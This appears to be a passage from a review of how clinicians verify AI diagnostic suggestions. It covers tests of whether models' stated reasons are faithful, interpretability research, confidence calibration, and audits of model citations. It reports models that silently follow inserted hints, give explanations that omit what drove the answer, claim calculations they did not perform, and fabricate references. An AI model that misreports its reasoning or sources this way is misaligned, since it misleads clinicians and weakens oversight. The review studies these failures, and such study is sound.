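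Survey respondents gave explanations a lower priority than the research literature might suggest. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a systematic review, found that 14 of 16 articles on explainability stressed the need for explanations after the output. People who are asked about explanations in an interview will probably say they want them, whereas the Chinese physicians had to weigh explanations against speed and proof that the system works.

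### What a check of a suggested diagnosis needs

Together, the studies support a list of seven things a clinician needs to check a suggested diagnosis. An invented case shows what each might look like. A 71-year-old man has had aching shoulders and hips for a month and is stiff for over an hour every morning. His C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, is 48 mg/L (normal is below about 5). He started a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, three months ago, and according to his notes he struggles to get out of a chair. A language model suggests polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory disease that causes pain and stiffness around the shoulders and hips, and recommends steroid tablets.

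| What the doctor needs | In this case | Which studies support it |
|---|---|---|
| Findings used | His age, the aching, the morning stiffness and the raised C-reactive protein | Rahman and colleagues: 10 of 14 wanted data they could act on |
| Findings against | Trouble getting out of a chair, if the cause is weakness and not pain | *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*: doctors wanted to be able to disprove the AI |
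| Missing data | No creatine kinase, a blood test for muscle damage | Rahman and colleagues: 9 of 14 wanted more than vital signs, such as the patient's history (indirect support) |
| Alternatives | Inflamed muscles, muscle damage from the statin, rheumatoid arthritis, cancer | Dreher and colleagues: 14 of 17 used AI for further ideas, such as other diagnoses |
| Confidence | Whether polymyalgia is nearly certain or only slightly ahead of the alternatives | Rahman and colleagues: 6 of 14 wanted the level of certainty or possible bias |
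| Source | A current guideline, open at the passage on what to exclude before giving steroids | Dreher and colleagues: 12 of 17 checked standard sources; Super and colleagues: some physicians judged the sources cited |
| Performance on similar patients | How often the model is right about older patients with muscle pain in general practice | Zhang and colleagues: 48% wanted developers to use data from similar patients |

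If the model listed only the four findings it used, the doctor would have little to object to, since all four are in the record and fit polymyalgia. The other items give her things to check. She tests the man's strength and finds weakness in his thighs and upper arms, which polymyalgia doesn't usually cause. She then orders the creatine kinase, which is ten times the upper limit of normal. This makes muscle inflammation or damage from the statin much more likely, so she stops the statin and refers him urgently. Steroids might have eased his symptoms for a while and delayed the right diagnosis.

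There is least evidence that clinicians want to be told which data are missing. The intensive-care staff wanted the system to take in more about the patient, and one Dutch doctor had learned that a fuller prompt gives a better answer, but neither is a request for a list of tests that nobody has done. The case for including such a list comes mostly from how diagnoses go wrong. There is a little more evidence that clinicians want to see findings against the suggestion. In the think-aloud study by Rahdari and colleagues, clinicians liked diagrams that showed which treatments the system had ruled out and why.

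Clinicians disagree most about how a system should show its confidence. Some of the Australian staff wanted confidence intervals or a graded indicator, but the clinicians in the think-aloud study rejected percentages. One said that 63% confidence didn't correspond to any decision she makes. Yet the design that was received most favourably gave each antibiotic a numerical score. Perhaps a number is useful for comparing options but not for deciding whether to act on a single one. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, the staff who run heart-lung machines similarly preferred a decision tree to a probability chart. For the man with aching shoulders, it might be more useful to say that a high creatine kinase would make polymyalgia unlikely than to call the diagnosis 80% certain.

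Seven items are also a lot to read. Half of the Australian participants wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional, but the American clinicians disliked having to click or zoom to find information. A short table might satisfy both groups, though probably not if it came with every suggestion during a busy shift.

The list only partly solves the problem the German trainee described. The line "creatine kinase not measured" could prompt a doctor who would never have thought of the test. But if the same model writes the list, it may leave out the test for the same reason it suggested polymyalgia. Clinicians could instead write a fixed checklist for each common diagnosis, but less common diagnoses would then have no checklist.

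### What stated preferences cannot show

People's accounts of how they check may not match what they do. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training*, 67% of the medical students and residents who used generative AI said they compared its output with validated sources most of the time or always. Rahdari and colleagues watched clinicians at work and found that they skimmed the model's answer in 70% of encounters. These were different people doing different tasks, so the two figures don't prove that the students and residents exaggerated. But most doctors know they are supposed to check, and Dreher and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of pressure may have influenced their own interviews.

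Even when clinicians answer honestly, they can report only the errors they noticed. Five of the German trainees reported few or no false statements from the models they used. Their questions may have been easy, or they may have missed the errors, and they have no way of knowing which. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey about AI-drafted clinical documents such as discharge summaries, health professionals said they checked an average of 70% of drafts line by line, and 64% had come across a clinically relevant error. Those who trusted the tools more checked less thoroughly, which would also give them fewer chances to find reasons to distrust them.

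Clinicians' preference for a feature doesn't show that it helps them. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* found no correlation between physicians' satisfaction with answers to complex medical questions and objective measures of citation quality. It concludes that health systems shouldn't rely on physicians to act as gatekeepers for this information. A doctor might want the model's reasons and still accept more wrong diagnoses after reading them. Only an experiment that compares clinicians with and without those reasons can show whether they help.

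## Whether a model's stated reasons and confidence can be relied on

Clinicians want to know which findings a suggestion is based on and how certain it is, and a language model will give both when asked. Researchers usually test whether the stated reasons are faithful by changing the question and comparing the answers, without examining the model's internals.

### Removing a cited finding and asking again

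The simplest test deletes one cited finding from the question and runs the model again. If the answer changes, the finding probably mattered. If it doesn't, the model may have cited the finding without using it. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, turned this test into a score for each question:

causal faithfulness score = (cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) ÷ (all cited concepts)

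In the worked example, an exam question describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart. Her mother took lithium early in pregnancy and had an alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had to choose the most likely further finding. It chose low parathyroid hormone, saying that the baby had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition that affects the heart, face and parathyroid glands. It cited five concepts in support.

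| Cited concept | Answer after removal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features (jaw and palate) | Unchanged | Unused |
| Cardiac anomalies (the great vessel) | Changed to a sign of blocked bowel | Causal |
| Maternal substance use | Unchanged | Unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Causal |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Changed | Causal |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 0.60. Across six models and 150 exam questions, the average score was 0.233. Correct answers averaged 0.212 and incorrect ones 0.398, a pattern Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. They think a model can reach the right answer through a shortcut and then justify it in plausible clinical language. A doctor who learned from such a justification might apply the wrong reason to her next patient.

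### Why a low score doesn't prove the reasons false

The same test gives a poor result even for a system whose reasons are known for certain. On the points-based score for a clot in the lung, the breathless 72-year-old woman had 3 points for her calf, 2 for her heart rate and 1 for her operation, and needed 4 for a scan. Removing the calf finding leaves 3 points, which changes the recommendation. Removing the heart rate leaves 4 and removing the operation leaves 5, so neither changes it. The score's faithfulness is therefore 1/3, although these three findings are its only reasons. If the hospital lowered the threshold to 3 points, no single removal would change the recommendation and faithfulness would be zero.

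A finding can contribute to an answer even if removing it wouldn't change the answer, because the other findings support the same answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) raises this objection to a similar test, which can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that the remaining text makes redundant.

Redundancy could explain much of the correctness paradox. An easy question often contains several findings that all suggest the same disease, so models get it right and removing one finding makes no difference. This fits the data from Bolla and colleagues, who sorted the questions by how well the models answered them. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, averaged 0.035 on the 102 easiest questions and 0.382 on the 23 hardest. They suspect that models rely more on shortcuts when questions are easy, but their test can't be used to distinguish shortcuts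 from redundant evidence.

Answers also change when the clinical content stays the same. In another experiment, Bolla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword each question in three ways while keeping every clinical detail. One of the three rewordings of the newborn's case changed the answer from low parathyroid hormone to a chromosome deletion. The table compares the two experiments.

| Model | Accuracy | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
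|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82% | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 28% | 51% |

Averaged over the six models, rewording changed the answer about 22% of the time, nearly as often as removing a cited concept. For DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, removal had more than twice the effect of rewording, which suggests that these two models used some of the concepts they cited. OpenBioLLM's answers changed so often after rewording that its removal figure gives almost no evidence of whether it used the concepts it cited. The formula does not subtract the rate at which rewording alone changes answers.

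Instability may also raise the score for wrong answers. When a model gives two options similar probabilities, its answer will often switch after any edit and is also more likely to be wrong. As expected, models scored lower on questions they answered consistently (a correlation of −0.47), because an answer that rarely changes will rarely change after a removal.

In the newborn's case, the question as printed contains neither "DiGeorge syndrome" nor "hypoparathyroidism", both of which the model inferred. Deleting these phrases therefore leaves the question unchanged, so any change in the answer must have another cause, perhaps random sampling. Excluding the two concepts would lower the score from 3/5 to 1/3.

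Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that removal can overestimate or underestimate how much a model uses a concept. Most of their models were also small or old by the standards of September 2026. The 23.3% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a leading model cites findings it didn't use, but it is reason enough not to assume that a model needed every finding it listed.

### Measuring how far the answers shift

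An earlier method avoids some of these problems by measuring changes in the probabilities of the answers. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, had GPT-4o rewrite each question without one concept and then collected 50 responses to each version from the model under test. They calculated the effect of removing the concept as

effect = Σ p(after) × ln[p(after) ÷ p(before)]

summed over the answer options. Suppose a model recommends outpatient therapy in 80% of responses and admission in 20%, and both fall or rise to 50% once the patient's pulse is missing from the question. The effect is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. The test that counts changed answers could easily miss this shift.

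The second quantity is how often the model's explanations present the concept as influential. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all the concepts in a question. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite the concepts with large effects, and close to 0 if there is no relation. Unlike the score from Bolla and colleagues, this measure also falls when an explanation leaves out something important.

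On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. In one question, the model has to choose the long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. She is alert and oriented, with a blood pressure of 88/55 and a pulse of 55. She says she is fat, and she refuses fluids and meals.

Removing the woman's mental state on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recommendation more than removing any other concept (an effect of 0.32), yet none of the model's explanations mentioned it. All of them mentioned her vital signs (0.07), and 96% mentioned her refusal of treatment (0.10). A doctor who read these explanations would check her blood pressure without learning that the recommendation depended more on her being alert.

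Matton and colleagues give wide 90% intervals for the overall scores, such as 0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes when it rewrote the questions. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated, which is common in medicine. For example, when a question omits a patient's fever, a model can often infer it from a high white-cell count.

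### Tests on leading commercial models

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the latest versions available to the researchers, on 100 medical exam questions. Each model had to list up to five reasoning steps and support each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time. This ensured that the removed text had been in the question, which was not guaranteed in the newborn's case.

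About 10% of the removals changed the answer. This is lower than in the tests on smaller models, but the larger models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly, so redundant evidence may have had more influence. Afolabi and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound because they removed only one step at a time.

Afolabi and colleagues also found that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and took this as a sign that the models had composed their reasons after reaching their answers. The difference was clear only for ChatGPT-5, at 28 percentage points, and that model's correction rate is based on just the eight questions it had answered incorrectly. Overall accuracy fell slightly after removals for all three models. The reported rates imply that, for ChatGPT-5, removals made more right answers wrong than they corrected wrong ones.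 Afolabi and colleagues call the result likely evidence of unfaithfulness, not definitive proof.

### Influences that the explanation leaves out

Other tests add something to the prompt that should not affect the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the first well-known demonstration, by Turpin and colleagues in 2023. They arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options and often justified wrong answers in detail.

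Afolabi and colleagues found that a similar pattern had almost no effect on the newer models, but an explicit hint had a large one. When they added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", naming a wrong option, ChatGPT-5 chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. Barez and colleagues report similar figures from outside medicine, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an inserted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

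A patient's notes often contain something like a hint, such as the family doctor's suspicion of embolism in the breathless woman's record. If a model repeats that suspicion without citing the family doctor, the hospital doctor counts one opinion twice, once from her colleague and once from the software. The comparison isn't exact, because a line stating the correct answer is closer to an instruction than to a colleague's suspicion. A model may also be right to give some weight to the opinion of a family doctor who has examined the patient, but the hospital doctor still needs to know that it did.

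Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that tests with hints confuse an incomplete explanation with a false one. A short text can't describe everything in a computation spread across billions of parameters. On reasoning tasks outside medicine, many of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, including more than half of them for some models. When models could generate more text, the hint appeared in their explanations much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Some hints affected the answer through the written reasoning even though the explanation didn't mention them.

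This is a good reason not to call every omission unfaithful, but it helps a clinician less, because the influence an explanation omits may be the one she needed to know about. She can still use an incomplete list of reasons to decide what to look up, but not to rule out that the model copied her colleague's suspicion.

A model can also make a mistake in its written reasoning and still reach the right answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then, without comment, uses the correct value of 13. A doctor who found a similar mistake in a model's drug calculation would have good reason to recalculate the dose, but the model's dose might be right.

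Medical researchers often assume that a model's written reasoning shows how the model works. Barez and colleagues searched 1,000 papers on chain of thought and judged that 14 of the 35 medical ones relied on this assumption for their main claims. The count is approximate because GPT-4o sorted the papers. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether written reasoning is faithful to the model's actual process before making such claims, while continuing to use it for communication and monitoring.

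Monitoring requires less of the text, because only some warning signs need to appear there. A reader learns something useful if a model writes that it is following the family doctor's suspicion, but little if it doesn't. In the test with wrong hints, someone who read Claude's explanations would have noticed the hint's influence in about half of the cases, but hardly ever with ChatGPT-5 or Gemini. Afolabi and colleagues used a text search to find mentions of the hint, so they may have missed a few subtle ones.

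### Agreement between models as a check

A doctor who doubts one model's reasons may ask another model the same question. Bolla and colleagues compared all 15 pairs of six models and found that the two models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. This overlap is the number of concepts both models cited divided by the number that either cited. Two lists of five concepts with one in common overlap by 1/9, or 11%, so the typical pair shared less than one concept.

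They conclude that two models can agree without corroborating each other's reasoning, but the low overlap is weak evidence for this. When the same model answered the same question repeatedly, its own lists of reasons overlapped by only 3% to 14% on average. Lists from two different models therefore differed roughly as much as repeated lists from one model. Some of the difference may also be in the wording, for instance if one list has "DiGeorge syndrome" and the other has "22q11.2 deletion", the genetic fault behind it.

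The number of shared errors is more worrying. MiniMax-M2.5 and MedGemma gave the same answer to 94% of the questions, or about 141 of 150. In the removal experiment, MiniMax answered 128 correctly and MedGemma 133. If each model gave the same answers in both analyses, both were right on at most 128 questions, so at least 13 of their shared answers were wrong. If their errors were independent, they would choose the same wrong option less than once in 150 questions on average.

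A doctor who accepted every answer on which these two models agreed would be wrong at least 9% of the time, compared with 11% if she relied on MedGemma alone. Models learn from much of the same text, so they may well repeat the same misconception. Disagreement is more useful because it means at least one model is wrong.

### Looking inside the model

Testing a model from the outside can show that its explanation omits something, but not how the model produced its answer. Atakishiyev and colleagues distinguish mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation, from explaining individual outputs. Researchers begin with activations, the numbers that pass through the model's layers. They can't simply label each artificial neuron with a single function, because a neuron usually takes part in many unrelated ones.

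A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that translates these activations into more readable units called features. It learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of features while keeping most of them at zero, by minimising

(error in rebuilding the activations) + λ × (total activity of the features)

The designer chooses λ, and a larger value leaves fewer features active at once. Researchers then label each feature based on the texts that activate it. If a feature is active mainly in passages about Texas, they label it "Texas".

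In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a related tool with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The tool was part of a replacement model that approximately reproduced the original. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features increased or decreased the activity of others and drew these effects as an attribution graph. They removed minor connections and grouped similar features by hand. Because the graph described the replacement model, they treated it as a hypothesis about the original and tested it by suppressing features in the original.

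In one example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, the features for Dallas activate those for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model output "Sacramento". Replacing the features gives better evidence than deleting a word from the question, because the researchers changed the intermediate step and could predict the result.

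In a medical example, Lindsey and colleagues report that the model identified candidate diagnoses from the symptoms and used them to help choose follow-up questions. In a comparable experiment on the case of the breathless woman, researchers might suppress the features for embolism and check whether the model stopped asking about chest pain. If it did, the model had probably used embolism as a step in choosing that question.

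The same research suggests why a model's stated reasons can differ from its computation. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the model adds 36 and 59 by using one pathway to estimate the total and another to find the last digit. When someone asks how it did the sum, it describes the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain arithmetic from what people have written and learned to calculate separately. Similarly, a medical model could reproduce one of the many standard textbook justifications for diagnosing an embolism, regardless of what led to its suggestion.

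Stated reasoning is sometimes accurate. Anthropic found features for the intermediate steps the model described when it had to find the square root of 0.64. But when it had to work out the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that Anthropic found no trace of.

These methods are still far from useful in a consultation. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successful examples captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. In 2025, people at Anthropic needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. A patient's notes may run to thousands of words, and a doctor has only minutes to spend on them. The labels and groupings also depend on specialists' judgement, so two teams might simplify the same graph differently.

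Researchers also need access to the model's activations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for drawing attribution graphs of popular open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A hospital that buys access to a closed model can't use the software on that model.

Other research on the internal workings of medical models is coarser. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* compares where five models store knowledge about ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs. Llama 3.3 70B does most of its processing of medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. Knowing this could help developers correct or retrain the model, but it doesn't explain why the model made a particular suggestion for one patient.

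### Calibration of stated confidence

A doctor who can't check the reasons might use the model's confidence to decide which suggestions need closer attention. This works best when the confidence is calibrated, meaning that suggestions given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The table gives invented results for 200 suggestions.

| Stated confidence | Suggestions | Right | Share right | Gap |
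|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |

Researchers often summarise such a table with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of suggestions. Here it is (100 × 15 + 60 × 10 + 40 × 0) ÷ 200 = 10.5 percentage points. If the doctor checks only suggestions with a confidence below 90%, she skips 100 suggestions. She expects five of them to be wrong, but they contain 20 of the 54 errors.

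A model's confidence should be well calibrated, but it also has to be higher for right suggestions than for wrong ones. The software was right 146 times out of 200, so it would have been perfectly calibrated if it had given every suggestion a confidence of 73%, but the doctor would not have known which ones to check.

A user can ask a model to state its confidence as a number, but the model generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its text. In the newborn's case, GPT-4o-mini gave its answer a confidence of 85 out of 100 but produced a different diagnosis for one of three rewordings.

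Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives its most common answer. Bolla and colleagues ran each question ten times on six models. The models' average consistency ranged from 73% to 96%, and their accuracy from 55% to 87%. A hospital that treated consistency as confidence would have overestimated every model's accuracy, by 8 to 18 percentage points. A model that has learned something false can repeat it in every run. Consistency still carried some information, since the most and least consistent models were also the most and least accurate.

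### Measuring how strongly a case supports a diagnosis

A third approach uses the probabilities that a model gives to words. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, gave a model the description of a case followed by "The final diagnosis is" and measured how predictable each candidate diagnosis was. For a diagnosis of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

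perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A lower perplexity means that the diagnosis is more predictable to the model. For the breathless woman, suppose that the model gives "pulmonary" a probability of 0.60 and "embolism" a probability of 0.90 after "pulmonary". The perplexity of "pulmonary embolism" is then (0.60 × 0.90)^(−1/2), or about 1.4. "Pneumonia", as a single token with a probability of 0.15, has a perplexity of about 6.7.

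One study measured the perplexity of possible diagnoses that three older models had listed for 392 published case reports. The median perplexity was 43.3 for correct diagnoses and 133.3 for incorrect ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect diagnosis, the correct one would have the lower perplexity about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Within a single patient's list, the correct diagnosis scored better than the average incorrect one in roughly 90% of cases. But it didn't reliably score better than the strongest incorrect candidate, which is the comparison a doctor most needs.

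Perplexity also depends on how a diagnosis is worded. For one patient, "metastatic pancreatic adenocarcinoma" scored 9.0, while the case report's description of the same disease scored 12.2. A rare disease with an unusual name may score badly even when the findings fit it well. Hirosawa and colleagues calculated the scores with a small general-purpose model, and a larger or medical one might do better. They don't recommend using perplexity alone to reorder a list of diagnoses.

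A more clinical approach to uncertainty is to train a model to recognise when a patient's notes contain too little evidence for a confident diagnosis. The language model ConfiDx, described in 2025, is an example. Its developers trained open-source models with 70 billion parameters on diagnostic criteria and patients' notes. They also trained the models to name the most likely disease, explain the diagnosis and explain what evidence was missing. Training raised diagnostic accuracy by more than 68% relative to the original models. On published case reports, ConfiDx scored between 0.80 and 0.90 for recognising uncertainty, whereas large commercial models scored between 0.45 and 0.65.

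The developers ran these comparisons themselves, and newer commercial models might do better. Detecting missing evidence is also different from calibration, because a patient can meet every criterion for one disease but actually have a different one. But such a warning gives the doctor something specific to check, like the missing creatine kinase result for the man with aching shoulders. She can confirm that the result is missing without knowing how the model produced the warning.

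## Whether the cited sources support the claims

A citation also gives the doctor something specific to check, because she can open the source and compare it with what the model wrote.

### Four questions about one citation

*When fluency outpaces provenance* also includes more general versions of the three questions about a cited source (whether it exists, supports the claim and applies to the patient). Audits of citations suggest adding a question after the first, whether the reference leads to the paper it describes, because it can lead to a different real paper.

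Suppose a scan has confirmed the clot in the breathless 72-year-old woman's lung, and she also has severe kidney disease. A model generates the claim that a certain anticoagulant causes no more bleeding than warfarin in patients with severe kidney disease, and cites a trial. The doctor finds the trial in PubMed, the main American index of medical papers, and its title, authors, journal and year match the citation. But she reads in the methods section that the researchers excluded everyone with severe kidney disease, so the trial can't support the claim, even though it is real and concerns the right drug.

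If the model had written that the drug caused no more bleeding in patients with healthy kidneys, the trial would have supported the sentence, but the citation still would not have helped with this patient. A program with access to PubMed can answer the first two questions in seconds. Someone has to read the source to answer the third, and must also know about the patient to answer the fourth.

### Whether the reference exists and is the one described

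A model without a search tool generates references the same way it generates other text, one token at a time. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) turned off search in GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 and asked each for ten recent papers on each of ten topics in neurocritical care (intensive care for conditions such as brain injury and stroke). Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which model had produced them. They found an inaccuracy in 55.0% and could not find the cited publication for 28.3%. DeepSeek fabricated 8% of its references, GPT 27% and Grok 50%.

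Fabricated references lacked an identifier, such as a PubMed number, more often than the others did (54% against 26%). A missing identifier is still a weak warning sign, because by these figures about one in five references with an identifier was also fabricated. Looking up the identifier is a better check, since only three of the 85 fabricated references had one that worked.

Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, tested the ordinary paid version of the chatbot with web search available, but didn't control or record when the model used it. Five medical students each asked the same 70 questions, drawn from four orthopaedic guidelines, and compared the 2,736 references they received with PubMed. They classed 7.13% as fabricated and found 49.34% correct in all seven details they checked. The PubMed number was wrong in 37% of references and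 the title in 31%, often because the model had blended the titles of similar studies. Only 28 of the 350 answers had an entirely correct reference list.

Bernstein and colleagues call 49.34% an upper bound on the reliability of the citations, because they didn't check whether the papers supported the answers. But the figure is an upper bound only on the share of references that are accurate and also support the answer. A doctor can often find the right paper despite a wrong page number, and that paper may well support the claim. The fabrication rate was much lower than the 27% for GPT-5.3 without search, but the two audits differ in topics, prompts and definitions, so search may explain only part of the difference.

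*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models, working from memory, on 36 scenarios about rare neuromuscular diseases. Four of them gave no relevant PubMed IDs when they weren't asked to cite sources. When three models were told to give a PubMed ID for every claim, only 6% to 8% of the IDs didn't exist, but about 80% belonged to papers in unrelated fields. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave 577 IDs, and 15.3% of them led to papers on neuromuscular disease.

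These citations mostly lead to real papers that don't support the claims. PubMed assigns its numbers roughly in sequence, so an invented number will often belong to some paper. A doctor who only checks that the link works would be falsely reassured. Even the 15.3% is a generous estimate of support, because Ahmed and colleagues counted any paper in the right field as relevant.

### Whether the source supports the sentence

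*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known audit of whether cited sources support a model's claims. Its program, SourceCheckup, splits an answer into separate statements, retrieves the cited pages and uses a language model to judge whether they support each statement. The researchers automated the work because expert annotation is expensive and models change quickly, as the preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) explains.

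Between 50% and 90% of the answers from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. But the result shows that a search tool isn't enough, because even when it finds a real page on the right subject, the model can add a detail that isn't on the page.

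Ahmed and colleagues tried to prevent this by building a database in which each medical fact carries the PubMed number of its source, and having GPT-4.1 write its answers from those facts. All 203 PubMed numbers it cited were real and in the right field. Ahmed and colleagues also report 99% "claim-support agreement" in an audit of 200 claims, which is the share of claims that the cited abstract did not contradict. The abstract directly supported 53% of the claims. For the rest of the 99%, it was on the right topic but did not support the specific claim. In one of the two contradictions, the model gave the prevalence of an antibody as 6% and cited a paper that reported 4.2%.

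The full papers may support more of the claims than their abstracts do. GPT-4.1 also both wrote the answers and judged them. For comparison, Ahmed and colleagues gave the model much of the same material as plain text, and it produced no verifiable citations. That text did not include PubMed numbers, so the model had none to copy. This weakens their conclusion that traceable answers need a structured database.

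Researchers often don't report checking whether the retrieved evidence supports a system's output. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reviewed 157 studies of health-care systems that retrieve documents before answering. The researchers reported no such check in 116 of them and checked individual claims or statements in only 17.

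### Audits of OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence, which searches the literature before answering, cites references that exist. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* compared the models' advice about surgery for a birth defect of the penis. Two reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's references, but only 5 of 33 from ChatGPT-4o and 3 of 40 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those two models had mostly mentioned guidelines without enough detail for a reader to find the document. DeepSeek fabricated 13 of its 39 references.

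In the blinded evaluation by Feng and colleagues, physicians compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence and three general models, using surveys that OpenEvidence sent out. OpenEvidence did best on source quality, where its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 39 percentage points. But the physicians in the main analysis saw only the text of each answer, without its citations. A smaller group who did see the citations gave similar results. Physicians took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and give five ratings, which left most of them little time to open sources. Their agreement about which answer was easier to verify was only slightly better than chance. The ratings probably measure how well sourced an answer looks rather than whether its sources support its claims.

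Most users may judge citations only by how they look. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, five physicians at an Israeli hospital submitted 50 dilemmas about their own patients and rated answers from GPT-4o, o1 (an OpenAI reasoning model) and OpenEvidence. The physicians were no more satisfied with OpenEvidence, even though it fabricated no references and 65% of o1's didn't exist.

The researchers suspect that automation bias explains why physicians' satisfaction was unrelated to citation quality, but the questionnaire may be a simpler explanation. Physicians rated eight qualities, such as clarity, length and time saved, none of which concerned the references. Most ratings were also close to 4 out of 5, which leaves little variation for citation quality to explain. With only five physicians, the study is too small to determine the cause.

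Researchers in that study also judged whether each source matched the text it accompanied and was relevant to the dilemma. Across the three models, 88% of the references that existed met both criteria. Of these studies, this one came closest to testing support, but a relevant source can still leave part of a sentence unsupported. None of the studies measured how often OpenEvidence's sources fully support its individual sentences.

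*Promise or Precaution* concerns the fourth question, whether a source applies to the patient. Eleven clinicians in six countries, including Kenya, Oman and Uruguay, searched OpenEvidence for ten common conditions and stated where they worked. They rated 88% of the searches as completely or almost entirely accurate, but answers to searches from the United States matched management guidelines better than those from elsewhere. The study is small and exploratory, but it illustrates how a reference can support a recommendation that a doctor in Nairobi can't follow, for instance because the drug isn't available there.

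### Quoting the passage beside the claim

A developer can shorten the check by having the model copy the relevant passage next to each claim. An ordinary program can then confirm, character by character, that the passage is in the named document. This answers the first two questions without relying on any model's judgement, and the doctor reads a line or two to answer the third.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well 14 models support their clinical claims with quotations. They used four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and had GPT-4o-mini write 222 questions that the guidelines could answer. For each question, they gave every model the same guideline sections and told it to attach a word-for-word quotation to each clinical claim. A language model then judged whether the quotations alone supported every point of the claim. The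 table gives results for seven of the models, as percentages of each model's claims.

| Model | Has a citation | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | Supported after a further search of the same sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 98% | 37% | 85% |
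| Kimi K3 | 98% | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 56% | 25% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50% | 36% | 13% | 29% |

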